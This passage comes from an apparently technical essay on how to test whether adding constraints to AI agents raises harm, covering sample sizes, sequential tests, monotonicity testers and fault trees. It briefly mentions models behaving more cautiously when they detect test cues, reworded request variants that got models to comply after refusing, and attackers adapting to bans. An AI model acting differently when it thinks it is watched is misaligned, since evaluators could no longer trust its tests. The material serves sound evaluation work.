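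Suppose she runs each of 200 tasks nine times in each configuration, which makes 1,800 runs per configuration, and sets a margin of 2 percentage points. For each task she subtracts the share of harmful runs without the ban from the share with it. These differences average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 12 points across tasks. The standard error of the average is $12/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.85$ points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is

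$$0.5 + 1.65 \times 0.85 \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

This is below 2, so she can rule out a rise as large as the margin. She uses the 200 differences rather than 3,600 separate runs because runs of the same task tend to be similar.

### Failing to find a rise is not showing that there is none

Suppose an evaluator does only 100 runs in each configuration and finds 5 harmful ones without the ban and 7 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the ban is safe, because a test of this size would detect a true rise from 5% to 7% only about 15% of the time. Her results are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 7.5.

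Reporting both limits avoids this mistake. The table gives one-sided 95% limits on the change in the rate of harm, and the margin is 2 points.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.9 | no rise as large as the margin |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | a rise, but smaller than the margin |
| 2.3 | 5.0 | a rise larger than the margin |
| −3.5 | 7.5 | inconclusive |

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds a similar distinction into software that tests whether a change has made an agent worse. Each test returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", and a "fail" requires a drop in performance that is both statistically significant and larger than a set margin.

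The same approach can test the version in distribution. The office agent's harms have only four sizes (5, 30, 50 and 80), so the evaluator compares the share of runs that reach each size. To conclude that no share has risen by the margin or more, she needs all four upper limits to be below the margin. She can use the usual 5% level for each, because a single failure blocks the conclusion. To claim that some share has risen, she needs a stricter level, such as 1.25% for each, because running four tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a rise by chance.

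A tail average needs more data than these figures suggest. The worst 5% of 1,800 runs is only 90 runs, and a few extreme harms among them can largely determine the average.

### How many runs it takes

For independent runs, the number needed in each configuration to detect a rise from $p_C$ to $p_D$ is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\big[p_C(1-p_C) + p_D(1-p_D)\big]}{(p_D - p_C)^2}.$$

The constant 1.645 gives a one-sided test a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives it 80% power, so it misses one in five real rises of that size. To rule out a rise of $\delta$, the evaluator replaces the denominator with $(\delta - (p_D - p_C))^2$.

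| Aim | True rate without | True rate with | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect a rise | 5% | 7% | 1,740 |
| detect a rise | 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 |
| rule out a rise of 2 points | 5% | 5% | 1,470 |
| rule out a rise of 2 points | 5% | 4% | 590 |
| rule out a rise of 0.1 points | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12,400 |

Comparing rates of a rare harm takes many runs, even when the constraint doubles the rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,740 runs would produce fewer than two harmful ones on average. If a constraint actually reduces harm, ruling out an increase larger than the margin takes fewer runs (fourth row), because the true effect is further from the margin.

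The cost depends on the agent. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would cost roughly $17,000 to $52,000, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would cost $185,000 to $555,000. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. At that price, even the larger test would cost about $1,100. An evaluator with a small budget can test simple tasks thoroughly or complex ones roughly, and should set a wider margin for complex ones.

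### Memory and context

Resetting the agent's memory before each run keeps the runs independent, but it hides any harm that builds up over time. Suppose that after a week under the ban, the office agent discovers the public file-sharing site and saves a note recommending it. From then on, it exposes every report it sends. A test that wipes the notes after each task would record only occasional exposures.

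If the agent will keep its memory in use, the evaluator should test whole histories, for example a simulated month of work that starts with or without the ban, and score the total harm in each. A hundred histories of 30 tasks each count as 100 observations, not 3,000, so this kind of test needs 30 times as many tasks for the same number of observations. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that tests of agents should cover states and sequences of actions as well as single replies.

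A result from one setting may not hold in another. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of Moshood and colleagues' original requests, but for about 7% of the refused requests, at least one variant led to real compliance. The evaluator should therefore vary the wording of tasks, the surrounding documents and the order in which tools appear, and use the same variations in both configurations.

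A model may behave more cautiously when it sees signs that a run is only a test, such as customers named "Test User 1". The constraint itself may be such a sign if it produces messages like "network disabled in sandbox", and the restricted agent would then look safer in the test than it is in real use. To check this, the evaluator can run both configurations with and without the signs and see whether the constraint's effect changes. Detecting a change as large as the effect itself takes about four times as many total runs as detecting the effect.

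### Updates and repeated looks

A test result applies to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider changed the model without notice. When a model changes, the evaluator should retest the agent both with and without the restriction, because the update may have changed the unrestricted agent as well.

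Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a constraint has no effect and the evaluator tests it after each of twelve monthly updates at the 5% level, she has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. If she repeats every test that raises an alarm, using fresh runs, and acts only if the second test also raises one, the chance falls to about 3%. But this lowers the power from 80% to 64%, so she needs more runs in each test to compensate.

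Looking at the results while a test is still running has a similar effect. An evaluator who checks five times, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, raises a false alarm about 13% of the time. If she plans the five checks in advance and requires significance at about the 1.7% level each time, the overall rate stays at 5%.

Some methods let the evaluator check the results after every run. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, she updates a ratio that measures how well the data fit one hypothesis compared with another. Suppose she knows from long experience that 5% of the restricted agent's runs are harmful, and she wants to test whether an update has raised the rate to 7%. The ratio starts at 1. Each harmful run multiplies it by $0.07/0.05 = 1.4$, and each harmless run multiplies it by $0.93/0.95 \approx 0.979$. For a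 false-positive rate of about 5% and power of about 80%, she stops when the ratio either reaches 16, in which case she reports a rise, or falls to 0.21, in which case she accepts the old rate.

She would need about 400 runs on average if the rate is still 5% and about 500 if it has risen to 7%, compared with about 820 for a test of fixed length. These numbers are smaller than those in the earlier table because she compares one measured rate with a known one. Bhardwaj reports that the method reduced the number of runs by 78%, but gives the usual reduction as about 50%, which is closer to the result here. The reduction is larger when the true rate is far from both hypotheses. For example, the test would end after 74 runs if the agent did no harm.

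Bhardwaj's software can also compare agents by their "behavioural fingerprints", short numerical summaries of which tools they used and how each run unfolded. In his experiments, this method detected 86% of changes where pass-or-fail tests detected none. An evaluator could use it to detect that an update has changed the agent, but not to test a constraint for monotonicity. A constraint is meant to change behaviour, and a changed fingerprint does not show whether harm went up or down.

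### Adaptation

Attacks that worked on the unrestricted agent are a poor test of the restricted one. An attacker who can no longer get records by email might ask for a link to a shared folder, and nobody would have thought to include that request before email was banned. The evaluator should search for attacks again after adding the constraint, and try any new ones on the unrestricted agent as well.

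People adapt more slowly than attackers. An employee who reads every payment request carefully in the first week may approve them without looking by the tenth week. A large company can test for this by introducing the approval step in randomly chosen offices and comparing harm there with harm in the other offices, both at the start and after a few months. Employees in the same office influence each other, so the sample size is the number of offices, and few companies have enough offices to detect a small effect.

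### What no sample can show about a worst case

All of these methods test realised harm. Even 18,500 runs in each configuration would probably miss a one-in-a-million leak, so the runs give only a lower bound on the worst case. To confirm that the constraint does not raise the true worst case, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the harm the restricted agent can do. Showing that the constraint does raise it requires an upper bound for the unrestricted agent, because some harm under the constraint must exceed everything that was possible before. These bounds have to come from knowledge of how the system works, for example that the bank's software rejects every payment above $1,000. If she can establish that the constraint is a pure restriction, the subset proof shows without any runs that the true worst case does not rise.

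## Testing many restrictions in combination

Most agents run under several constraints at once. An owner who can switch each of $n$ constraints on or off has $2^n$ possible configurations. Each configuration has $n$ neighbours that differ from it in one constraint, so there are $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ neighbouring pairs. The office agent's original three restrictions give 8 configurations and 12 pairs. Ten constraints give 1,024 configurations and 5,120 pairs.

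With three constraints, the configurations are the corners of a cube, and the pairs that differ by one constraint are its edges. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) extends this to a hypercube for any number of on-off settings and groups the edges into slices, one for each setting. With ten constraints, each slice has 512 edges, because an owner can add a given constraint to any of the 512 combinations of the other nine. A metric is monotone exactly when it does not rise along any edge as the constraint is added. Checking the edges is enough because an owner can always reach a more constrained configuration by adding one constraint at a time.

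With ten constraints, each one can be added to 512 combinations of the other nine, including none of them. An evaluator who adds each constraint only to the unrestricted agent tests one of these cases per constraint and leaves the other 511 untested.

### Constraints that interact

Suppose the office agent can warn its owner about faults by email or chat, and occasionally leaks data through each channel. For simplicity, assume that banning one channel does not move its leaks to the other. The table gives expected harm per 1,000 tasks.

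| Restrictions in force | Leaks by email | Leaks by chat | Unreported faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| no email | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| no chat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| no email, no chat | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Each ban alone halves the harm, but both together more than double it because the agent can no longer warn anyone. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one constraint depends on whether another is in force. Without an interaction, the two reductions of 10 would add up and leave no harm.

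Testing every pair of constraints would not always be enough either. If the agent had a third channel for warnings, any two bans would look harmless, and only adding the third would do damage. Constraints can also interact in the other direction. The ban on emailed attachments raised harm by itself but reduced it to zero once the owner had also blocked the public file-sharing site.

A violation may occur on only one of the 5,120 edges, so only a complete check can rule out violations. With 1,740 runs in each configuration, enough to detect a rise in the rate of harm from 5% to 7%, a complete check would take about 1.8 million runs. At the earlier prices of 3 cents to $15 a run, the check would cost $53,000 to $27 million.

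### Property testing

Computer scientists have studied how much a tester can learn about such a function from a small share of its values. To apply their results, suppose each configuration either passes or fails a test, such as whether expected harm stays below 30. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if configuration $x$ passes and 0 if it fails. The function is monotone if adding constraints never turns a pass into a fail.

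The distance of $f$ from monotone is the smallest share of configurations whose results would have to change to make $f$ monotone. In the email and chat example, only the last row fails. Changing that one result out of four makes the function monotone, so its distance is 1/4. The distance can't exceed 1/2, because changing every instance of the less common result makes $f$ constant, and therefore monotone.

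A property tester looks up the results of a few configurations, each lookup being a query, and then accepts or rejects the function. It must

- accept every monotone function
- reject, with probability at least 2/3, any function whose distance from monotone is more than $\varepsilon$.

The tester may give either answer for functions in between. With ten constraints and $\varepsilon$ = 10%, it has to catch functions that would need at least 103 of their 1,024 results changed to become monotone.

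### The edge tester

Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues (2000), in *Testing Monotonicity*, analyse a simple tester that checks random edges:

1. Pick a configuration and one of the $n$ constraints at random.
2. Switch that constraint on if it was off, or off if it was on, and look up the results of both configurations.
3. If the less constrained configuration passes and the more constrained one fails, reject.
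4. Otherwise start again, and accept after about $n/\varepsilon$ rounds without a violation.

This tester never rejects a monotone function, because such a function has no violated edges. It usually rejects functions that are far from monotone, because at least a share $\varepsilon/n$ of their edges are violated, as Goldreich and colleagues prove. With ten constraints and $\varepsilon$ = 10%, at least 1% of the edges are violated, which means at least 52 edges.

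The proof repairs the function one constraint at a time. For each constraint, it goes through all the edges in that constraint's slice and swaps the two results wherever they are in the wrong order. Goldreich and colleagues show that sorting one slice keeps the earlier slices sorted and never adds violations to the later ones. So the function is monotone after the last constraint, and the number of swaps is at most the number of edges violated at the start. Each swap changes two results. If at least 103 results have to change, there must be at least 52 swaps, and therefore at least 52 violated edges.

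If 1% of edges are violated, 110 random edges contain at least one of them with probability 2/3. The number of edges grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, while the number of configurations doubles with each one:

| Constraints | Configurations | Random edges needed for $\varepsilon$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 330 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 1,100 |

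The edge tester requires the ability to choose neighbouring configurations. Results from randomly chosen configurations, such as those in a company's old logs, seldom include two that are comparable. Goldreich and colleagues show that, for small $\varepsilon$, a tester limited to random configurations needs on the order of $\sqrt{2^n/\varepsilon}$ results. With 30 constraints and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, that is about a million, compared with about 30,000 rounds of the edge tester.

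### Adding several constraints at once

Suppose one constraint out of 100 turns every pass into a fail, and the others have no effect. A random edge has a 1% chance of involving the bad constraint. If the tester instead compares a random configuration with the same configuration plus ten more constraints, the ten include the bad one about 10% of the time.

Longer jumps can also miss a violation, because some of the other constraints may repair the damage before the jump ends, so that both ends pass. The best length depends on the function. *A o(n) monotonicity tester for Boolean functions over the hypercube* (2013) combined single steps with longer jumps and was the first to need fewer than about $n$ queries. Khot, Minzer and Safra (2015), in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems*, reduced the number to about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.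 Their tester picks the length of each jump at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about $\sqrt{n}$.

This improvement does not help an evaluator with ten constraints. Jumps can then only have length 1 or 2, and with $\varepsilon$ = 10% the formula gives about 316 queries, compared with 100 for $n/\varepsilon$, ignoring constant factors. Jumps reduce the number of queries only when $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 32% for ten constraints and 1% for 10,000. Khot and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and show that, among testers that compare pairs chosen in advance and never reject a monotone function, no method of a similar form beats the better of the two.

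### Why no tester can do much better

An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers, as an evaluator does when following up a suspicious result. For ten years nobody knew whether adaptive testers could manage with far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ queries. In November 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* that they cannot. For any exponent below one half, such as 0.49, there is a distance from monotonicity at which every tester needs at least about $n^{0.49}$ queries. This holds even for two-sided testers, which may wrongly reject a monotone function up to a third of the time.

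The proof constructs two families of functions that a tester with too few queries cannot tell apart. Both families use random conditions, such as "these constraints are all in force" or "none of these is in force", to divide the configurations into an enormous number of cells. In the monotone family, a coin toss for each cell determines whether all its configurations pass or all fail. In the other family, the results in every cell depend on the same hidden constraint, and a coin toss for each cell determines whether adding that constraint turns fails into passes or passes into fails.

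To tell the families apart, a tester has to compare two configurations that lie in the same cell and differ in the hidden constraint. Changing many constraints at once tests many candidates in one query, but changing many more than $\sqrt{n}$ usually moves the configuration into a different cell. Each query can therefore test only about $\sqrt{n}$ candidates, so testing all $n$ takes about $\sqrt{n}$ queries.

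Earlier proofs used fewer layers of conditions and a separate hidden constraint for each cell. They established bounds of only $n^{1/4}$ and later $n^{1/3}$, because a tester could first learn which constraints a condition did not mention and then change those in bulk. Chen and colleagues prevent this by using more layers and one hidden constraint for all cells.

The distance at which their bound holds shrinks as the exponent approaches one half. This left open the possibility of a faster tester for some fixed distance, such as 0.1%. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) closed this gap a month later by combining many copies of a function into a larger one. The larger function is monotone if the original is, and far from monotone if the original is even slightly non-monotone.

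These bounds apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible function, including ones designed to make violations hard to find. A real agent is often easier to diagnose. In the email and chat example, the agent's log would contain two failed attempts to send a warning.

### Graded scores and random draws

An evaluator who reports a harm score instead of a pass or fail can still use the edge tester. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (Black, Kalemaj and Raskhodnikova, 2020) shows that about $n/\varepsilon$ queries are still enough, however many values the score can take. But longer jumps save less as the number of values grows. For $r$ values, the paper's tester needs about $r\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ or $n/\varepsilon$ queries, whichever is smaller. *Distance-Sensitive Property Testing Lower Bounds* (2013) proves that once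 the number of values reaches about $\sqrt{n}$, every tester needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ queries. The office agent's worst case takes four values, which is above the threshold of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$.

Distance from monotone counts how many scores are out of order, but not by how much. A rise from 50 to 51 counts the same as a rise from 5 to 80, so an evaluator also needs to record the size of each violation.

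*Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (Chakrabarty, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real experiments because every query is a random draw. It studies how to test whether a probability distribution over the hypercube is monotone, meaning that switching a setting on never makes a point less likely. With ordinary samples, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with $n$. If the tester can fix some settings and draw the rest at random, about $n/\varepsilon^2$ draws are enough, and no tester of this kind can do much better.

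Their algorithm is again an edge tester. It draws a point, picks one setting, fixes all the others, and then draws repeatedly to see which value of the free setting is more common. An evaluator could similarly run two neighbouring configurations equally often and compare how many harmful incidents each produces. Suppose she records 40 incidents, 28 of them in the more constrained configuration. If the constraint had no effect, the chance of a split at least this unfavourable to it would be less than 1%.

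Chakrabarty and colleagues also address how to allocate a limited number of draws. A violation may be large on a few edges or small on many, and the tester doesn't know which. So their algorithm divides its draws among several approaches, ranging from testing a few edges with many draws each to testing many edges with a few draws each.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over directly

Most of this theory assumes that a query returns the function's exact value, but an evaluator has to estimate each value from many runs. Checking 110 edges, with 1,740 runs in each of the two configurations an edge connects, takes about 383,000 runs, and the answers are still uncertain.

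The edge tester rejects at the first violation, so it is very sensitive to noise. If no constraint has any effect and the evaluator tests each edge at the 5% level, she can expect 5.5 false alarms from 110 edges. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.6%, so she would reject nearly every agent. Testing all 5,120 edges would produce about 256 false alarms.

Black and colleagues describe tolerant testing, which other researchers introduced to handle noisy inputs. A tolerant tester must accept functions that are close to monotone as well as those that are exactly monotone. This is nearly the same task as estimating a function's distance from monotonicity, which is harder than ordinary testing. The method that Black and colleagues analyse estimates this distance to within a factor of about $\sqrt{n \log n}$, or roughly 5 for ten constraints, even ignoring constant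 factors. Tolerance also means accepting a few wrong values, and it does not determine how many runs the evaluator needs to estimate each value.

Noise can also hide violations. Suppose three constraints each raise the rate of harm by one percentage point, from 5% to 8% in total, and each estimate has a margin of error of one point either way. No two neighbouring estimates are clearly different, but the first range (4–6%) and the last (7–9%) do not overlap. The evaluator should therefore compare configurations several constraints apart as well as neighbours. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) uses a related idea for machine-learning models whose predictions should be monotone. For example, a cancer patient's predicted survival should fall as the stage of the disease rises. The method widens each prediction into a range and checks whether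 some monotone function fits inside all the ranges.

Even a perfect tester may not protect the owner, because a function can be close to monotone and still be wrong for the configuration the owner deploys. At a distance of 1%, up to ten of the 1,024 configurations have the wrong result. A random edge has a 1 in 512 chance of touching the deployed configuration, so 110 random edges miss it about 81% of the time. Random configurations also differ from those people tend to use. In 89% of them, three to seven of the ten constraints are in force, while a cautious owner may have nine or ten. Overman and colleagues define distance under any distribution of inputs, so an evaluator can give more weight to the configurations in use, but the edge tester's guarantee assumes that all configurations count equally.

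### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. For 5,120 tests the level becomes about 0.001%, and detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 7,400 runs per configuration instead of 1,740. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as much. It applies the strictest level to the strongest result, then relaxes the level slightly for each weaker one.

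Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls a different quantity, the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. An evaluator who allows 10% can expect about one in ten of her alarms to be false, which is acceptable if she plans to investigate each one anyway. When tests use the same runs, one unlucky sample in a configuration can affect all ten of its edges. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid in that case, but the standard guarantee for Benjamini and Hochberg's may not hold.

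Another option is to retest each alarm with fresh runs. Of 256 false alarms, a second test at the 5% level leaves about 13, and a third leaves fewer than one on average. Isotonic regression does not help here because it assumes monotonicity, the property being tested.

An evaluator who wants to show that no constraint raises harm by more than a set margin can test each constraint at the usual 5% level, but every test has to succeed. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding when the constraints are harmless, ten independent tests all succeed only 11% of the time, so she needs more runs per test.

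### A plan for ten constraints

Suppose an owner has deployed an agent with all ten constraints on, and about 5% of its runs are harmful. The evaluator first looks for duplicate configurations. For example, if one constraint cuts off the network and another filters network traffic, the filter does nothing while the network is off. She can therefore skip a quarter of the 1,024 configurations. She then tests outward from the deployed configuration, beginning with those most similar to it.

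| Stage | Configurations | Runs in each | Total runs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deployed configuration and its ten neighbours | 11 | 3,300 | 36,300 | 10 |
| deployed configuration with two constraints lifted | 45 | 340 | 15,300 | 45 |
| random edges, five for each constraint | up to 100 | 340 | 34,000 | 50 |

Starting from the deployed configuration, the evaluator lifts one constraint at a time and tests whether harm falls. In the email and chat example, lifting either ban from the doubly restricted agent lowers harm from 45 to 10, so this stage finds the interaction that testing each ban alone would miss. She divides the 5% significance level by ten, and with that threshold 3,300 runs per configuration are enough to detect a difference between 5% and 7%. If the owner uses several configurations, each one needs this stage.

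Lifting one constraint may change nothing because another has the same effect. For example, a ban on outgoing messages and a cut network connection may each be enough to stop the agent's warnings, in which case harm falls only when the owner lifts both. The evaluator therefore compares the deployed configuration with each of the 45 configurations that lack two of its constraints. With 340 runs per configuration, she can distinguish a 5% rate of harm from a 10% rate. She can also reuse these runs if the first stage leads the owner to drop a constraint, because the nine configurations with one constraint fewer than the new deployed configuration are among the 45.

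The evaluator picks five random edges from each slice, so she tests every constraint in five different contexts. A constraint might double the rate of harm in only half of all contexts. If each test in those contexts has an 80% chance of detecting the increase, she misses it in all five tests about 8% of the time.

The last two stages are for screening, so the evaluator uses the ordinary 5% level and expects about five false alarms from the 95 comparisons. She then repeats each comparison that raised an alarm. Because she uses new runs in both configurations, she only has to divide the 5% level by the number of comparisons she repeats. With five repeats, she tests each at the 1% level, which takes about 550 runs per configuration, or 5,500 in total.

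The plan takes about 91,000 runs, a twentieth of the number needed for a complete check. That costs about $2,700 at 3 cents a run, but between $455,000 and $1.4 million at $5 to $15 a run. An evaluator with an expensive agent should drop the random edges, then the pairs, and keep the first stage because it concerns the agent that people use.

If no alarm survives, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that harm doubles on at most about 9% of all edges. This doesn't usefully limit the distance from monotone, because the bound of Goldreich and colleagues only caps that distance at ten times the share of violated edges, or about 90%, and no function is more than 50% away. To rule out a distance above 10% with the same tests, she would need about 470 random edges.

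An eleventh constraint would double the number of configurations to 2,048. It would add one neighbour, ten pairs and five random edges to the plan.

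## Whether monotonicity should be required

An evaluator can test whether a metric rises when someone adds a constraint. A regulator, or a developer setting its own rules, could refuse to use any metric that does. The requirement could apply to the formula or to the numbers that evaluators report. These are different requirements, because even a monotone formula can produce estimates that rise by chance or because the search for the worst case was weak.

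### The case for a requirement

The first premise is that safety scores guide decisions. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers define measurable tiers for the main risks and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Companies also set their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these and finds that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks depends on the additional harm expected, while OpenAI's depend on what a model can do. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit, which would give scores even more influence.

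The second premise is that a metric discourages safeguards if its score rises when a developer adds a real restriction. Suppose a developer may deploy an agent only if it scores below 60. The agent scores 55, and the developer adds a restriction that lowers the true worst-case risk but raises the score to 62. The developer then has to remove the restriction to keep the agent in use. This premise depends on the score rising when the actual risk does not. If the restriction makes the agent more dangerous, a higher score should discourage it.

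The third premise is that a violation exposes a faulty test. A pure restriction can't raise the true worst case, so if the estimate rises, the test or the formula is wrong, or the restriction isn't pure. FIRST repaired its CVSS formula after finding such a reversal. But this premise supports looking for violations rather than preventing them, because if software adjusts the reported numbers so that they never rise, evaluators lose this way of finding faults.

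### The case against

A metric forced to be monotone cannot report a constraint that does harm. Suppose a constraint raises the true worst case from $R(C)$ to $R(D)$. A monotone metric $m$ has $m(D) \le m(C)$, so it must understate the risk with the constraint, overstate the risk without it, or both. The two errors add up to at least the true increase:

$$\big(R(D) - m(D)\big) + \big(m(C) - R(C)\big) \;\ge\; R(D) - R(C).$$

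The filter that interrupted the insurance renewal raised the worst case from 80 to 90, so a monotone metric must be wrong by at least 5 for at least one of the two configurations. More testing can't remove this error, because the monotonicity requirement causes it.

The same problem affects realised harm. The rules in Dai and Wang's experiment prevented far more abnormal actions than they introduced, but a metric that can never rise when rules are added would not have shown an increase even if they had introduced more than they prevented.

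Supporters of requiring monotonicity can reply that the evaluator should be more pessimistic about the unconstrained system and assume it could already cause the harm. Engineers have argued for decades over a very similar choice.

### Coherent systems

Reliability engineers describe a machine with $n$ parts by a structure function $\Phi$. Its input $x$ lists the state of each part, with 1 for working and 0 for failed, and its output is 1 if the whole machine works and 0 if it does not. *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) gives these definitions:

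- a system is monotone if $x \le y$ implies $\Phi(x) \le \Phi(y)$, so that repairing a part never breaks the machine
- it is semi-coherent if it is monotone, works when every part works and fails when every part fails
- it is coherent if it is monotone and every part matters in at least one situation

A constraint corresponds to a part of the machine, and a constraint in force corresponds to a working part. Semi-coherence excludes machines that always work or never work. A sensible requirement for safety metrics would likewise exclude a metric that gives every configuration the same score. Coherence is less demanding than strict monotonicity, since each part only has to make a difference in at least one configuration. The office agent's payment approval meets this condition, although it makes no difference by itself.

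Engineers often analyse failures with a fault tree, a diagram of how events such as the failure of a part combine to make the whole system fail. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961 and the study of a missile launch control system. An AND gate's output occurs if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs does. In a tree with only these gates, an additional failure can never make a failed system work again. A NOT gate can break this rule because, as *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) explains, it allows a working part to contribute to the system's failure.

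In a non-coherent fault tree, repairing a part can cause a failure. Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, call a part "repair critical" when the system is working but would fail if someone repaired that part. Sharvia and Papadopoulos (2008), in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, describe a system that fails catastrophically when parts A and B have failed and part C works. If all three have failed, repairing C first causes the catastrophe. They recommend repairing C last, although repairing either A or B before C would be enough in this example.

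The insurance example has the same structure. The company loses its cover when the script has cancelled the old policy and the filter works, blocking the new application. A broken filter would have let the application through.

### The dispute over non-coherent fault trees

The traditional advice, according to Sharvia and Papadopoulos, is to leave NOT gates out. If a working part can cause a failure, the design is poor and engineers should change it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 considers it very unlikely that one part's failure would happen to save the system. Most parts work nearly all the time, so leaving out the condition that a part works hardly changes the calculated risk.

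NOT gates also make the analysis harder. Suppose a malicious email causes a leak if the filter is off, and a two-step task causes damage if the filter is on. When the email and the task occur together, harm follows whether the filter is on or off. Some algorithms need an extra step to find such combinations.

Standard approximations can fail too. Jahanian gives a common upper bound on the probability of system failure,

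$$1 - \prod_i (1 - Q_i),$$

where $Q_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th minimal combination of events that causes it, and mentions that there are exceptions. For example, suppose a system fails when exactly one of two independent parts has failed, and each part fails 10% of the time. Each combination has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and they can't occur together, so the true risk is 18%. The formula gives 17.2%, which is too low for an upper bound.

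Defenders of NOT gates argue that the simpler, coherent trees leave out useful information. In an example that Sharvia and Papadopoulos take from Johnston and Matthews, a damaged pipe leaks only if oil is still flowing into it. A coherent tree records the cause of the leak as "pipe damaged", while a non-coherent tree records it as "pipe damaged and oil supply working". From the second version, the designer can see that an automatic shut-off would prevent the leak. The simplification can also distort probabilities when parts fail often, as a power supply might in a storm. If the pipe is damaged 1% of the time and the supply independently fails half the time, the coherent tree gives a 1% chance of a leak, but the true chance is 0.5%.

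In systems that perform several tasks, the simplification can also produce false cut sets, which are combinations of failures that the tree wrongly lists as enough to make the system fail.

Each side is right about a different use of the estimate. Leaving out the condition that a part works can only raise the calculated risk, so the coherent tree suits someone who needs a cautious upper limit. But it doesn't help in deciding whether to restore the oil supply, because it shows the same risk either way. The same is true when an evaluator carries the highest harm over to less constrained configurations. Her figure for the insurance example is a cautious upper limit with or without the filter, but it can't help the owner decide whether to install the filter.

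### Safety layers that start accidents

Some metrics are monotone by construction. Suppose dangerous events occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each safety layer independently fails to stop one in ten of them. With two layers, the accident rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 \text{ a year},$$

and a third layer reduces it to 0.0001. No layer can raise the result, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger.

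This holds even if the layers aren't independent. Jahanian's general rule multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of the next, given that the first has occurred. If the third layer shares a power supply with the second and fails half the time when the first two have failed, the result is 0.0005, which is five times the earlier figure but still below the 0.001 without the third layer.

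The formula is wrong when a layer itself causes accidents. Suppose the third layer sometimes shuts the plant down by mistake, and these shutdowns cause 0.002 accidents a year.

| Layers | Accidents the layers fail to stop | Accidents from false alarms | True total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| three | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |

The metric falls by 90% while the true accident rate more than doubles. The third layer prevents 0.0009 accidents a year, so it is worth having only if it causes fewer than that. Adding a term for the accidents that layers cause would correct the metric, but it would then no longer be monotone by construction.

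Anterola and colleagues similarly calculate the chance that a cyber attack succeeds by multiplying the probabilities that each necessary phase succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. A safeguard that adds another phase can't raise this product. But their formula for expected harm also includes the number of attacks and the harm from each success. Suppose a safeguard halves the success rate from 20% to 10%, and attackers respond by making 300 attempts a year instead of 100. Successful attacks then rise from 20 to 30 a year, but an analyst who updates the success rate without re-estimating the number of attempts would report a fall to 10.

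### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a provision that comes close to assuming monotonicity. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

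Under this provision, a developer compares a new model with a "safe reference model". For a given risk, the new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the developer has looked for risks and foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk
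- the developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safety measures, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one

The benchmark condition treats a model as no more dangerous than the reference model if it scores no higher. The other two conditions prevent this from being a general rule, because known facts can override the scores. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model.

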